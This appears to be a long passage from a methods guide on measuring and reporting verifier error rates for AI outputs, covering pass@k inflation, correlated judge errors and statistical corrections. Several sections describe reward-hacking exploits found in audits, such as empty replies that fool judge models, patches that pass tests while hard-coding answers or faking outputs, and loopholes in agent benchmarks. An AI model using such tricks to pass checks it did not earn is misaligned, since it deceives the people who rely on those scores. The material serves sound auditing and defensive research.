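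Checking selected outputs again with the same judge catches a smaller share of the errors than the judge's FPR on fresh outputs suggests. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers have a 10% chance of passing the judge each time, and the other half have a 50% chance. On 1,000 fresh wrong answers, the judge accepts 50 from the first half and 250 from the second, so its FPR is 30%. If it then judges those 300 again, it accepts 5 of the 50 and 125 of the 250, or 43% overall. The judge has not changed, but the first check removed most of the errors that were easy to catch.

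In Han's main example, a judge accepts 30% of errors that have not yet been checked, and two verdicts on the same error have a correlation of 0.3. The judge therefore accepts 51% of the errors that have passed one check and 62% of those that have passed two. If half the original answers are correct and the judge accepts all of those, 4.7% of the answers that survive five checks are wrong. If the checks were independent, only 0.24% would be wrong. Han has tested the theory only on simulated data, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any real judge.

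In the extreme case, a test suite without flaky tests has an FPR of 100% on outputs it has already selected, because it passes every incorrect one again. A different final grader helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes, so Han recommends a verifier from another model family or one that relies on another source of evidence. If a system submits selected outputs, its developers should audit a random sample of those submissions, because an FPR measured on unselected outputs will usually be too low for the selected ones.

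For a judge whose verdicts vary, authors can estimate how strongly its errors repeat by asking for two verdicts on each wrong output in a sample. If m₁ is the share of verdicts that accept and m₂ is the share of outputs that get two acceptances, the correlation between the verdicts is:

(m₂ − m₁²) / (m₁ × (1 − m₁))

In the example with 10% and 50% chances, m₁ is 0.30 and m₂ is 0.13, so the correlation is 0.19. Errors that always pass are much harder to identify. In Han's simulations, it was hardly possible with five verdicts per output to distinguish a case where 10% of errors always passed from one where those errors passed 97% of the time. Separating the two took 50 verdicts per output. The difference matters for repeated checking because, if 10% of errors always pass and half the original answers are correct, no number of further checks can raise precision above 91%.

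### What to state

A report of error rates should name the model that wrote the audited outputs, including the checkpoint if the model was still in training. It should also give the sampling settings, such as temperature and length limit. A short length limit cuts some answers off before they reach a conclusion. The verifier can easily reject these, which can make the FPR lower than it would be on complete answers.

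The report should identify the task set and describe its difficulty, preferably by giving the model's accuracy on it, which readers need for the wrong-share formula. If the problems vary widely in difficulty, the report should give separate results for the hardest ones. It should also state whether anything filtered or selected the outputs before the audit, and name any verifier that did.

A report that gives a sample size should also explain how the auditor drew the sample. Zhou and colleagues, for example, aimed for four correct and four incorrect answers per problem. That is a sensible way to measure the FPR and FNR, but precision in such a sample would not match precision in ordinary use. The report should also give the date, because a company can change a hosted model without changing its name.

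A paper about an imaginary mathematics model might contain this sentence:

> Our verifier is highly reliable, with a false-positive rate of about 2%.

A version that readers could use would be:

> On 14 September 2026 we drew one answer to each of 2,000 held-out competition problems from the final checkpoint (step 800), at temperature 1.0 with a limit of 16,000 tokens. We did not filter or select the answers. The verifier accepted 640 and rejected 1,360. Two mathematicians, who did not see its verdicts, checked the final answers in a random sample of 200 from each group. They found 9 wrong answers among the accepted ones and 4 correct answers among the rejected ones, which gives an FPR of 2.1% and an FNR of 4.3%. On the 500 problems that the starting checkpoint had solved least often, the verifier accepted 30 answers. The mathematicians checked all 30 and found 14 wrong.

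The FPR is still about 2%, but readers can now see that nearly half of the accepted answers to the hardest problems were wrong.

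## Searching for exploits and disclosing them

A random sample of outputs is a poor way to find exploits. Suppose one wrong output in 10,000 contains a trick that always fools the verifier. An audit of 200 wrong outputs has only a 2% chance of including one, and the trick adds just 0.01 percentage points to the FPR. But a system that draws 1,000 outputs for each of 100 problems it cannot solve will appear to solve nine or ten of them. In training, each reward for the trick makes it more common. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that an error's harm depends less on its rate than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. Authors therefore need to search for exploits deliberately as well as measure average error rates.

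### Judges that accept empty replies

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested judge models that could see the correct answer on ten replies that contained no answer, such as a single punctuation mark or a stock phrase for opening a solution. The researchers also measured how well each judge agreed with people on 500 ordinary responses, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

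| Judge | Agreement with people (kappa) | Empty replies accepted, average | Worst reply and dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-sub RM | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.87 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Master-RM-32B agree with human judgments about equally well, but Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepts two thirds of empty replies, while Master-RM-32B accepts fewer than 1%. An audit of ordinary outputs could not reveal this difference, because models seldom submit empty replies. Zhao and colleagues noticed the fault only when a training run collapsed and the policy wrote little except stock opening phrases.

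The size of the fault depends on the judge's configuration. Leaving the question out of the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate for empty replies from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions. Asking for reasoning first and taking a majority of five verdicts helped the 72B judge somewhat, but raised a 7B judge's average acceptance rate from 12.6% to 40.4%.

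Master-RM-32B does well because Zhao and colleagues trained it on 20,000 opening sentences labeled as wrong answers. Its 0.8% FPR applies only to the ten replies they tried, and a fixed list is a weak test. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) describes an automatic search among short replies that a judge model would be likely to generate itself. The search found sets of replies with an FPR above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, compared with 54–72% for the hand-picked ten. Gupta and Joshi call these rates an upper bound, because more realistic uses of the same text reached at most 58%. They also report that after researchers trained judges to resist the discovered replies, a new search still found replies with FPRs of 9% to 31%.

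### Attacks on test suites

The usual way to search for exploits in unit tests is to ask a strong model for wrong programs that pass them. The November 2026 version of Rajan's audit did this for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, received the problem report, the tests that a fix has to pass, the first 30 lines of the known fix and an instruction not to submit that fix. It proposed up to three patches per task.

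Patches passed the tests on 14 tasks (28.6%), but on three of these the only passing patches were copies of the known fix, apart from trivial differences in wording. Rajan removed the copies, then ran each remaining patch and the known fix on the same 6 to 12 inputs. On 11 tasks (22.4%), a passing patch behaved differently from the fix, and Rajan calls these tasks hackable. Gupta and Joshi still quote 28.5%, from before this correction, so a citation of a hackability rate should include the version.

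A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, hacked more than twice as many tasks with the same prompt. The figures for it are averages over three independent runs:

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | Patch differs from the fix on any tested input | Patch differs on an input the report describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 14 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 31–33 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 22–28 | 32.0% | 10.2% |

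The same 49 test suites thus produce rates from 8% to 58%, depending on the attacker, what it can see and what counts as wrong. The rate also depends on the number of runs, since each of the three runs with the known fix in view hacked 28 or 29 tasks, but together they hacked 35, or 71%. The last row is closest to training, where the policy would not see the fix. In that condition, 31% of the passing patches were the known fix, compared with 4% when the attacker could see what to avoid. Comparing the patches with the fix afterward is therefore even more important when an audit hides the fix from the attacker.

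The last column is the stricter measure because other differences from the known fix may be legitimate. These percentages don't estimate the rate for the full benchmark, because Rajan took the first tasks in the dataset's order, and they come from only 2 of its 12 software projects.

### Searches that need no attacker model

Fuzzing uses a program to generate the wrong answers. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* pairs a faulty verifier with a stricter one for each of three kinds of task. The faulty verifier contains common programming mistakes, such as checking too few fields. The fuzzer alters answers in labeled ways and logs both verdicts. Any answer that the faulty verifier accepts and the stricter one rejects is a candidate exploit.

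The faulty verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong mathematics answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls (structured requests to outside software) and 56% of the wrong programs. These errors formed regions where a small change to one exploit usually produced another. In a separate test on rewritten cases, 51% of the mathematics cases were candidate exploits at first. After one round of altering only the successful ones, the share rose to 100%, as it did for tool calls and programs.

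Exploits were also quick to find. A search that saw only the faulty mathematics verifier's rewards, and chose from a fixed pool of answers, found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 trials and within four in all 100. This was mostly because three quarters of the answers in the pool were exploits, so random draws would do about as well. The verifier's faults were also planted, and results on real software were milder. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, but those ten made up an entire category. The strict verifier in this comparison requires a clearly marked final answer, so a user with looser requirements might consider some of the ten acceptable.

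Some outputs are incorrect because they do something unrequested in addition to completing the task. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) looked for such outputs in the benchmarks AppWorld, where agents operate simulated everyday apps, and WorkArena, where they fill in business forms in a browser. Abrich started from the benchmarks' own correct solutions, added an unrequested change and inspected the saved data independently of the verifier.

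Abrich repeated the final write in 48 AppWorld tasks, and 39 of the runs passed. In 33 of these, the repetition added no record, so Abrich did not count them as errors. The other six created duplicates, such as a second payment request, and came from all three versions of two task templates. WorkArena's form verifier passed all 36 valid runs that had filled in an extra field when it was called once after submission. When called after every step, it caught the extra field in 16 of 24 runs.

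The two verifiers rejected 252 of 261 runs in which ordinary mistakes had left work missing or wrong. The other nine had saved a correct record anyway, so a false positive rate measured on such mistakes would have been zero. Abrich designed the changes after reading the verifiers' code, so the counts are not estimates of how common the loopholes are.

For formal proofs, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for faults in the problem statements instead of the answers. They wrote programs that flag suspicious statements in Lean, such as those with contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows. The programs produced 4,833 findings across five benchmarks. Only 398 findings came with machine-checked evidence of a fault, 208 of them in one small benchmark, and the other findings are warnings. The total is not an error rate, because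 the search covered 13 overlapping versions of the benchmarks and one statement can trigger several warnings.

Faulty problem statements can also raise or lower scores. Statements weaker than the intended problem are easier to prove and raise scores, while unprovable ones lower them. Two proving models solved none of 20 flawed problems, but after Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the statements, one solved three and the other solved two. The same study describes an exploit based on a bug in older versions of Lean, which could make a proof appear to succeed without the normal check by Lean's kernel, the small core program that verifies proofs. At least three proofs claimed for one trained model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, depended on this bug. Researchers can therefore trust Lean's acceptance of a proof only if the kernel actually checked it.

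### Whether exploits affected the scores

Models may not have exploited a task even if its tests can be hacked. Rajan looked for signs that they had in 134 public SWE-bench submissions. Sonnet 5.5 had hacked 28 tasks in its first run, and the submitted models passed those tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same difficulty. The gap was positive for 130 of the 134 submissions.

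Most of this gap arises because the comparison mainly separates tasks that are easy to pass from tasks that are hard to pass, so it is weaker evidence of inflated scores than it appears. The attacker passed the tests on only 32 tasks, with either a right or a wrong patch, and the 28 tasks are among them. Marking all 32 gives nearly the same gap, 27.1 points. When Rajan compared the hackable tasks with random sets of tasks that the attacker could pass, the first run's result could have been chance (p = 0.09). Combining the three runs gave a modest effect that was less likely to be chance (p = 0.014).

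The comparison cannot validate an audit either. Sonnet 4's original list of 14 tasks, which included three false alarms, gave a gap of 14.1 points, while the 11 confirmed tasks gave a gap of 7.6 points. A researcher who relied on the correlation would therefore have chosen the less accurate list.

Checking the outputs themselves gives better evidence. Rajan examined 873 patches that developers had used to train an open coding agent because the patches passed the tests. On a case described in the problem report, 19.4% behaved differently from the known fix. A model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong, and the estimate ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how many reviews had to agree. On DeepSWE, Rajan could hack 8% of tasks, but judged only 0.9% of the leaderboard's passing patches wrong. No person labeled any of these patches.

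Abrich found a similar gap between what a verifier permits and what agents gain from it. Of 249 older public AppWorld runs that created a payment request, 29 repeated the request, which is a natural mistake, and all 29 failed. None of the runs came from the two affected templates, so the loophole could still matter for those tasks.

### Checking that a repair worked

Adding a test does not always fix an exploit. Rajan had a model write tests to block the exploits it had found, and 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result (61.9%) failed on the known fix. Adding those 65 tests would have replaced false positives with false negatives. Rajan also used a judge model to assess whether each test blocked its exploit. Rajan could check 61 of the favourable verdicts by running the test, and 30 of them were wrong. In one run, the judge classified seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but execution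 confirmed only one.

A new test should count only if the correct solution passes it and the exploit fails it, as in TestJack. Rajan later required both conditions and obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the training data. Abrich applied the same standard to AppWorld, where one added check per template rejected all six duplicates and passed every correct run. The new checks also passed all 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had passed.

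Even valid repairs block only the exploits that somebody has found. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, a system that reads a benchmark's code, writes an exploit and can then patch the fault and attack again. It found 219 flaws across ten agent benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, repeated patching cut the share of hackable tasks from nearly 100% to below 10%. But BenchJack both wrote the patches and tested them, so a different attacker might still find exploits that work.

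SWE-Bench Pro shows that this can happen even after careful human work. Rajan hacked 23 of 100 tasks from the repaired version, although the attacker had only one attempt with the tests hidden and one with them visible. The attacker also produced passing patches for another 35 tasks, but Rajan could not determine whether they were correct, so between 23% and 58% of the sample is hackable.

### What an exploit entry should contain

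An exploit entry in a verifier disclosure describes one known exploit. It should start with the exploit's class and the affected tasks. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) sorts 3,632 successful attacks on 331 command-line tasks into 11 overlapping classes. The most common is a program that passes the tests but has no real logic, and others include fabricated outputs and altered timers. The class helps readers judge which claims are at risk. For example, an altered timer matters much more to a claim about speed than to one about correctness.

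The entry should then name the attacker and describe its budget, including what it could see and how many attempts it had. It should give the result of each independent run and explain how the auditor confirmed that the accepted outputs were wrong. Without these details, readers can't tell whether rates of 22% and 58% describe different tests or different attackers.

Authors should also count how often the exploit occurs in the outputs behind their reported result. If they haven't looked, the entry should say so, because readers may otherwise assume that the count is zero. Finally, it should state whether anyone has fixed the verifier, how they tested the fix, and whether the authors re-scored their results. For an imaginary study with 1,000 outputs, the entry might read:

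> We found that 19 of the 200 tasks, listed in Appendix C, could be passed by hard-coding answers to the tested inputs. We searched for exploits with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which saw the instructions and tests but not the reference solution and had three attempts per task. Three independent runs succeeded on 14, 12 and 15 tasks. We confirmed each exploit by running it and the reference solution on new inputs. Of the 615 passing outputs behind our headline score, 13 used the exploit. On 3 November 2026, we added tests that all the confirmed exploits fail and the reference solutions pass. Re-scoring lowered the result from 61.5% to 60.2%.

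### Reporting a search that found nothing

A failed search is worth reporting, but it supports a narrow claim. Rajan had an agent, Claude Code running Sonnet 5.5, attack 61 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific computing tasks. The agent had one attempt of up to an hour per task and had to try at least three kinds of attack without reading the tests or tampering with the grading. It succeeded on none of the tasks. If the 61 tasks were a random sample of similar tasks, this result would rule out a success rate above about 5% for that attacker under those conditions.

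Other methods did find faults. A simpler attack that could read the tests succeeded on one of 67 tasks in the same collection. Rajan also corrupted the reference solutions' outputs, for example by scaling numbers or deleting values, and ran them through the graders of 40 tasks. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs, and the agent had failed to exploit four of those. Systematic corruption can expose faults that an attacker looking for shortcuts may miss, such as a tolerance that is too wide or a field that the grader never reads.

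When a search finds no exploits, the report should also state how often the verifier returned a verdict. In the fuzzing study, a tool-call validator accepted none of 80 wrong calls, but only because it could not parse any of them. Authors can also test the search by planting a known fault in a copy of the verifier. If the search misses that fault, its failure to find others is only weak evidence that there are none. Authors should then write "this attacker found no exploit in 61 one-hour attempts", followed by the conditions, instead of "the verifier is robust".

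### Whether to publish exploits

The main objection to publishing exploits is that later models may train on the descriptions. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested a version of this concern in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They trained models on invented documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the user intended, but contained no demonstrations of it. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1%, while documents that described Claude as never doing it lowered the rate to 3.5%. The forum post *consider keeping your threat models private* argues from this result that publishing descriptions of AI threats may make AI more likely to carry them out.

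There is weaker evidence that a short exploit entry would teach models to cheat. Hu and colleagues trained on about 150 million tokens of text that portrayed cheating as part of the model's character. After realistic further training, attempts to overwrite tests fell back to about zero, though milder forms of reward hacking remained slightly more common. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), documents about misaligned AI raised the share of misaligned answers from 45% to 51% on one set of questions and had no effect on another. Adding examples of good behaviour helped much more than filtering out discussion of AI.

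Neither study tested working instructions for an exploit, which could both teach a model how to cheat and make it more inclined to. Abrich cites evidence that models trained in real production environments learn to hack rewards once they know how. The objection therefore applies more strongly to publishing a working exploit than to naming the type of exploit.

Secrecy offers limited protection because models also find exploits on their own. The policy trained by Zhao and colleagues began using the empty replies before the researchers knew of the exploit. Secrecy also keeps readers from discounting affected results and maintainers from fixing the verifier. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the risk of misuse but argue that building robust judges requires identifying their flaws first.

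Bercovich and colleagues go further and publish all 3,632 attack transcripts, partly so that others can study how to detect such attacks. In their own test, complete transcripts made attacks easier to detect. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of honest runs, a judge model caught 82% of the attacks when it could read the attacker's reasoning, but 44% when it could see only the actions.

A middle course is to publish the number of exploits found, their classes and their fixes, but withhold the working details. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) does this for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce content it would normally refuse. It reports results by attack category but withholds the prompts, templates and code, which authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine under controlled access. The reasons for secrecy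 are stronger here than for most benchmarks, because a jailbreak can produce dangerous content, while a flawed unit test usually just produces a wrong score.

Publishing a count while withholding the exploits makes mistakes harder for outsiders to catch. Rajan could correct 28.6% to 22.4% only by examining the individual patches, and a reader who had only the count would have had no reason to doubt it. Authors who withhold exploits should therefore save them and let independent reviewers run them.

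For most verifiers, authors should publish the exploit class, counts and affected tasks with the result, and send the working exploit privately to the verifier's maintainers. Abrich emailed both benchmarks' authors about the loopholes and also published the code and evidence. Once a tested fix is in use, authors have much less reason to withhold the exploit, and publishing it lets others check the finding and the fix.

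## Reporting error rates with pass@k and best-of-n results

A false-positive rate that barely affects a single-sample score can largely determine a score based on 100 samples, because the verifier could mistakenly accept any of the wrong outputs. Authors who report pass@k or best-of-n therefore need to calculate how their error rates affect the score at the number of samples they drew.

### How false positives grow with k

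Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, and the verifier has an FPR of 2% and an FNR of 10%. A sample has a 0.9% chance of being correct and passing (0.01 × 0.90) and a 1.98% chance of being incorrect and passing (0.99 × 0.02), so the verifier accepts 2.88% of samples. The probability that it accepts at least one of k independent samples is 1 − (1 − 0.0288)^k, and the probability that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.99^k. The verifier's precision is 0.9/2.88, or 31%, which is also the chance that an answer found by resampling until acceptance is correct.

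| Samples | Reported pass@k | True pass@k | Chance that resampling submits a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 25% | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | 95% | 63% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 31% |

The overstatement of pass@k peaks at about 37 points, near 56 samples. By 1,000 samples the overstatement has vanished, because the model has almost certainly produced a correct answer. This doesn't help the user of a resampling system, because the system will usually have stopped at a wrong answer long before then. At 100 samples, a paper could report 95% for a system that delivers a correct answer 30% of the time.

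An average FPR is not enough to correct such a score, because the inflation also depends on how the FPR varies across problems. If the model can never solve any of the problems, every acceptance is a false positive. An FPR of 2% on each problem then gives a reported pass@100 of 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. An FPR of 20% on a tenth of the problems and zero on the rest has the same average but gives only about 10%, and an FPR of 100% on 2% of the problems and zero on the rest gives 2%. An even spread inflates the score most because each problem can count as solved only once, however high its FPR. A reader who knows only the average can't tell where between 2% and 87% the inflation lies.

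Correcting the score with error rates therefore requires rates for each problem, and ruling out an FPR of 2% on a single problem takes about 150 checks with no false positives. Authors can instead replace c in the pass@k formula with the number of accepted outputs that a reference standard confirms.

The checks matter most on problems where the verifier accepted few outputs. With 200 samples and k = 100, a problem with one accepted output scores 50%, or 0% if that output is wrong. A problem with five confirmed outputs already scores 97%, so checking a sixth would barely change its score. Authors can therefore check every accepted output on rarely solved problems and stop early on the others. The corrected score still leaves out correct outputs that the verifier rejected. In the worked example, the corrected score would be about 60% instead of 63%.

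### The ceiling on resampling

Stroebl and colleagues measured these effects on real programs. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the verifier and the much longer HumanEval+ and MBPP+ suites as the reference standard. They sampled at least 200 programs per HumanEval task from each model (1,000 from the weak model Command Light) and at least 50 per MBPP task. For each task, they calculated the share of programs passing the original tests that also passed the longer suite, then averaged these shares over tasks. The average is the accuracy a system would reach if it could resample without limit.

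The share of accepted programs that were correct was lower for weaker models, falling almost linearly with single-sample accuracy. If a strong model's first attempt is correct more often than a weak model's accepted programs are, the weak model can't match it with any number of samples. Stroebl and colleagues found that this was true of many models compared with GPT-4o.

The errors were concentrated in certain tasks, as in the second example above. Precision was below 90% on 70 of the 150 retained HumanEval tasks and on 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, and these tasks accounted for most of the pattern.

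The design has some limits. Stroebl and colleagues dropped 43 tasks on which some program failed the original tests but passed the longer suite, so their verifier has no false negatives by construction. They also dropped 28 MBPP tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the longer suite, because the suite seemed faulty. They argue that if the reference standard has other flaws, the true gap can only be larger than the one they measured. That holds if the longer suites miss wrong programs, but if they reject correct ones, the true gap would be smaller.

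They then asked how many samples to draw when submitting a wrong program is worse than submitting none. A correct submission earned 1 point, a wrong one lost between 0 and 8, and no submission earned 0. They shuffled each model's 200 samples 1,000 times and averaged the reward for each number of samples drawn. With a 4-point penalty, the average reward peaked at five samples or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted.

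Later samples are worth less for the reason that Rao and colleagues' experiment illustrated: a task with several rejected samples is probably a hard one. The mathematical model of Llama 3.1 8B described earlier, in which the tests accept a quarter of wrong programs, shows the size of the effect. With 58% easy tasks (87% accuracy) and 42% hard ones (13%), the chances for each attempt are as follows, provided the tests rejected all earlier ones:

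| Attempt | Task is easy | Correct program passes | Wrong program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 17% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 21% |

If the penalty for submitting a wrong program equals the reward for a correct one, the system should stop after two attempts, because the third is more likely to produce a wrong submission than a correct one. If the penalty is twice the reward, it should stop after one. If the penalty is ten times the reward, even the first attempt has a negative expected value. If there is no penalty, the system should never stop, and it eventually submits a correct program for 72% of tasks and a wrong one for 28%.

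The optimal number of samples is therefore low only where a wrong answer is worse than none. On a benchmark that scores both as zero, extra samples never reduce accuracy. The optimum also varied by model. The share of wrong submissions rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, and Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. If authors report the shares of correct, wrong and missing submissions at each sampling budget, readers can judge the results by how harmful wrong answers are in their own setting.

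Wrong programs that passed also followed instructions about naming, line length and comments less often than correct programs did, which matters to anyone who maintains the code.

### Best-of-n and the highest scores

When a verifier gives scores instead of verdicts, its error rates depend on the threshold for accepting an output. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows these rates at every threshold. It plots the share of correct outputs that score above the threshold (1 − FNR) against the share of incorrect outputs that do (the FPR). Strict thresholds are at the left end of the curve, where the FPR is close to zero.

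Increasing n in best-of-n has a similar effect to raising a score threshold, although best-of-n has no fixed threshold. The highest-scoring of 100 outputs usually comes from the top 1% or so of scores, so only the left end of the curve matters.

Papers often summarise the whole curve by the area under it (AUROC), the chance that a random correct output scores higher than a random incorrect one. *UniScale* (2026), for example, reports an AUROC of 0.81 from 105,840 outputs and concludes that the scores are reliable enough for ranking and selection. Two imaginary verifiers show how little that number settles:

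- With the first, 62% of correct outputs score higher than every incorrect output. The other correct outputs are mixed evenly with the incorrect ones.
- With the second, 38% of incorrect outputs are mixed evenly with the correct ones. The other incorrect outputs all score lower.

Both have an AUROC of 0.81. If the model is right 10% of the time, best-of-100 selects a correct output more than 99% of the time with the first verifier and 23% of the time with the second. More samples would not help the second verifier. As n grows, the accuracy of best-of-n approaches

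accuracy × s / (accuracy × s + 1 − accuracy)

where accuracy is the model's single-sample accuracy and s is the slope of the ROC curve at its left end. For the second verifier s is 1/0.38, or 2.6. For the first, the curve starts with a vertical segment, so the limit is 100%.

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, analyse resampling until acceptance, which Dorner and colleagues had studied in *ROC-n-reroll*. They treat selection as a way of moving probability from a model's outputs in general to the correct ones. If nothing limits how far selection may shift the outputs, their result for the shortfall from perfect accuracy is:

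(1 − accuracy) × (1 − accuracy × J / acceptance rate)

J is Youden's index, 1 − FPR − FNR. In the worked example, J is 0.88 and the shortfall is 0.99 × (1 − 0.0088/0.0288), or 69%, which agrees with the 31% precision found earlier. The expected number of samples until the verifier accepts one is 1 divided by the acceptance rate, or about 35.

Authors need to report both error rates, not only J, because the acceptance rate in the formula also depends on them. A verifier with an FPR of zero and an FNR of 12% has the same J of 0.88, but every answer it accepts is correct. For repeated sampling, reducing the FPR from 2% to zero helps far more than reducing the FNR by the same amount. *T1* (2025) proves that, for a generator that is right half the time, best-of-n accuracy rises whenever the verifier gets better at rejecting wrong outputs.

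A best-of-n paper should give the share of correct outputs that score above the thresholds for false positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, and say how many incorrect outputs were used to set those thresholds. 500 incorrect outputs are too few to locate the 0.1% threshold. The paper should also plot the accuracy of the selected outputs, as judged by a separate grader, up to the largest n used. Readers can't safely extrapolate from results at small n, because those results depend on a different part of the ROC curve.

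### Re-grading and the Rogan–Gladen correction

The simplest remedy is to grade the selected outputs again with a stricter verifier. Best-of-n submits one output per problem, so a benchmark with 500 problems needs at most 500 checks, however many samples the system drew. This works only if the system doesn't also use the stricter verifier to select outputs. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) compares filters ranging from no filter to all the public and private tests on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. This comparison is informative, but the strongest filter is also the final grader, so its result shows only how often the system found a program that passes those tests.

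The Rogan–Gladen correction is useful when re-grading every output is impractical. It subtracts the FPR from the acceptance rate and divides the result by J. The correction applies to the share of outputs that a verifier accepts, so authors shouldn't use it on pass@k. In the worked example, doing so would give (0.946 − 0.02)/0.88, or 105%.

The valid way to calculate pass@k is to correct the acceptance rate on each problem first, but the result is sensitive to small errors in the estimated FPR. With the true error rates, the corrected accuracy is 1% and pass@100 is 63%. Estimating the FPR as 2.5% instead of 2% would lower pass@100 to 35%, and estimating it as 1.5% would raise it to 79%. Checking the accepted outputs directly is much safer.

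For a single-sample or best-of-n score, the correction is more practical, though it widens the margin of error. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected accuracy, where p is the acceptance rate on n outputs, a is the corrected accuracy, and the authors measured the FPR on m₀ incorrect outputs and the FNR on m₁ correct ones:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + a² × FNR(1 − FNR)/m₁] / J²

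Suppose a verifier accepts 31% of 1,000 outputs and has an estimated FPR of 10%, from 100 incorrect outputs, and an estimated FNR of 20%, from 100 correct ones. The corrected accuracy is 30%, plus or minus about 8 points. Using the reference standard on 200 random outputs, without the verifier, would give a margin of about 6 points. Lee and colleagues found that present judges are often too inaccurate for the correction to beat human labels alone. None of the seven they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' replies, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

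The Rogan–Gladen correction needs error rates that hold for the scored outputs, but it allows the model's accuracy to differ between the checked and scored outputs. Prediction-powered inference instead measures how much the verifier overstates accuracy on the checked outputs and subtracts that amount from the raw score. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that this method has a smaller variance than the correction in large samples, if the checked outputs are a random sample of the same population. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if accuracy differs between the two sets. Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice for authors who audit a random sample of their own submissions, while the Rogan–Gladen correction suits error rates measured on a set with a different share of correct outputs.

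### Requiring two successes

Another remedy is to change the statistic. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, used pass@k to compare image generators with faster versions trained to imitate them. They generated 256 images per prompt and used automatic evaluators to judge whether each one matched the prompt. The faster versions scored higher with one image per prompt, but the originals overtook them in 16 of 20 comparisons as the number of images grew.

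False positives could have produced some of that pattern, so Wang and colleagues recalculated the scores and counted a prompt as solved only if at least two of the k images passed:

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) − c × C(n − c, k − 1)/C(n, k)

The last term removes the cases with exactly one success. Almost all the results held. On one benchmark, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large overtook its faster version at 16 images instead of 8, and its lead at 256 images shrank from 6.3 points to 5.9. The one exception was that another model's 0.4-point lead became a 0.9-point deficit.

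Wang and colleagues call the statistic immune to false positives because it requires two successes, but two false positives on the same problem can still satisfy it. It works well if the verifier rarely makes even one mistake per problem. With their measured FPR of about 0.03% and 256 images, requiring two successes instead of one reduces the chance that an unsolvable prompt counts as solved from 7.7% to 0.3%. With an FPR of 2% and 100 samples, the chance falls only from 87% to 60%. If those errors are concentrated in a tenth of the problems, where the FPR is 20%, requiring two successes makes almost no difference.

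Requiring at least two successes also penalises correct but rare solutions. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, its pass@100 with a perfect verifier is 63%, but its chance of at least two successes in 100 attempts is 26%. Authors should therefore report this second figure beside pass@k as a sensitivity check.

### Calibration on mismatched pairs

To measure the FPR without human labels, Wang and colleagues paired each prompt with images generated for a different prompt, so any pass was a mistake. One evaluator passed 1 of 3,200 mismatched pairs and another passed 0 of 2,108. Even the second result is compatible with an FPR of up to 0.14%, at which 30% of unsolvable prompts would appear solved after 256 images. Showing that this share is at most 5% at k = 100 would require about 5,800 checks with no false passes.

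Mismatched pairs may also understate how often an evaluator accepts a model's own failures, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. An image of a couch is easy to reject for a prompt about a pink car, but a model's own failures are usually closer to correct, such as a red car, and an evaluator may accept those more often. Running a program against another problem's tests would have the same weakness. Like other constructed errors, mismatched pairs are best used to check for gross faults.

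### Whether shared errors cancel in comparisons

One objection to this work is that most papers compare models, and errors should cancel if the same verifier graded both. Wang and colleagues make this argument for moderate sampling budgets. If the verifier accepts every correct output and has the same FPR on every problem for both models, the ranking in expected scores can't change. But the reported difference in pass@k equals the true difference times (1 − FPR)^k, so with an FPR of 2% and 100 samples, a true lead of 20 points appears as less than 3.

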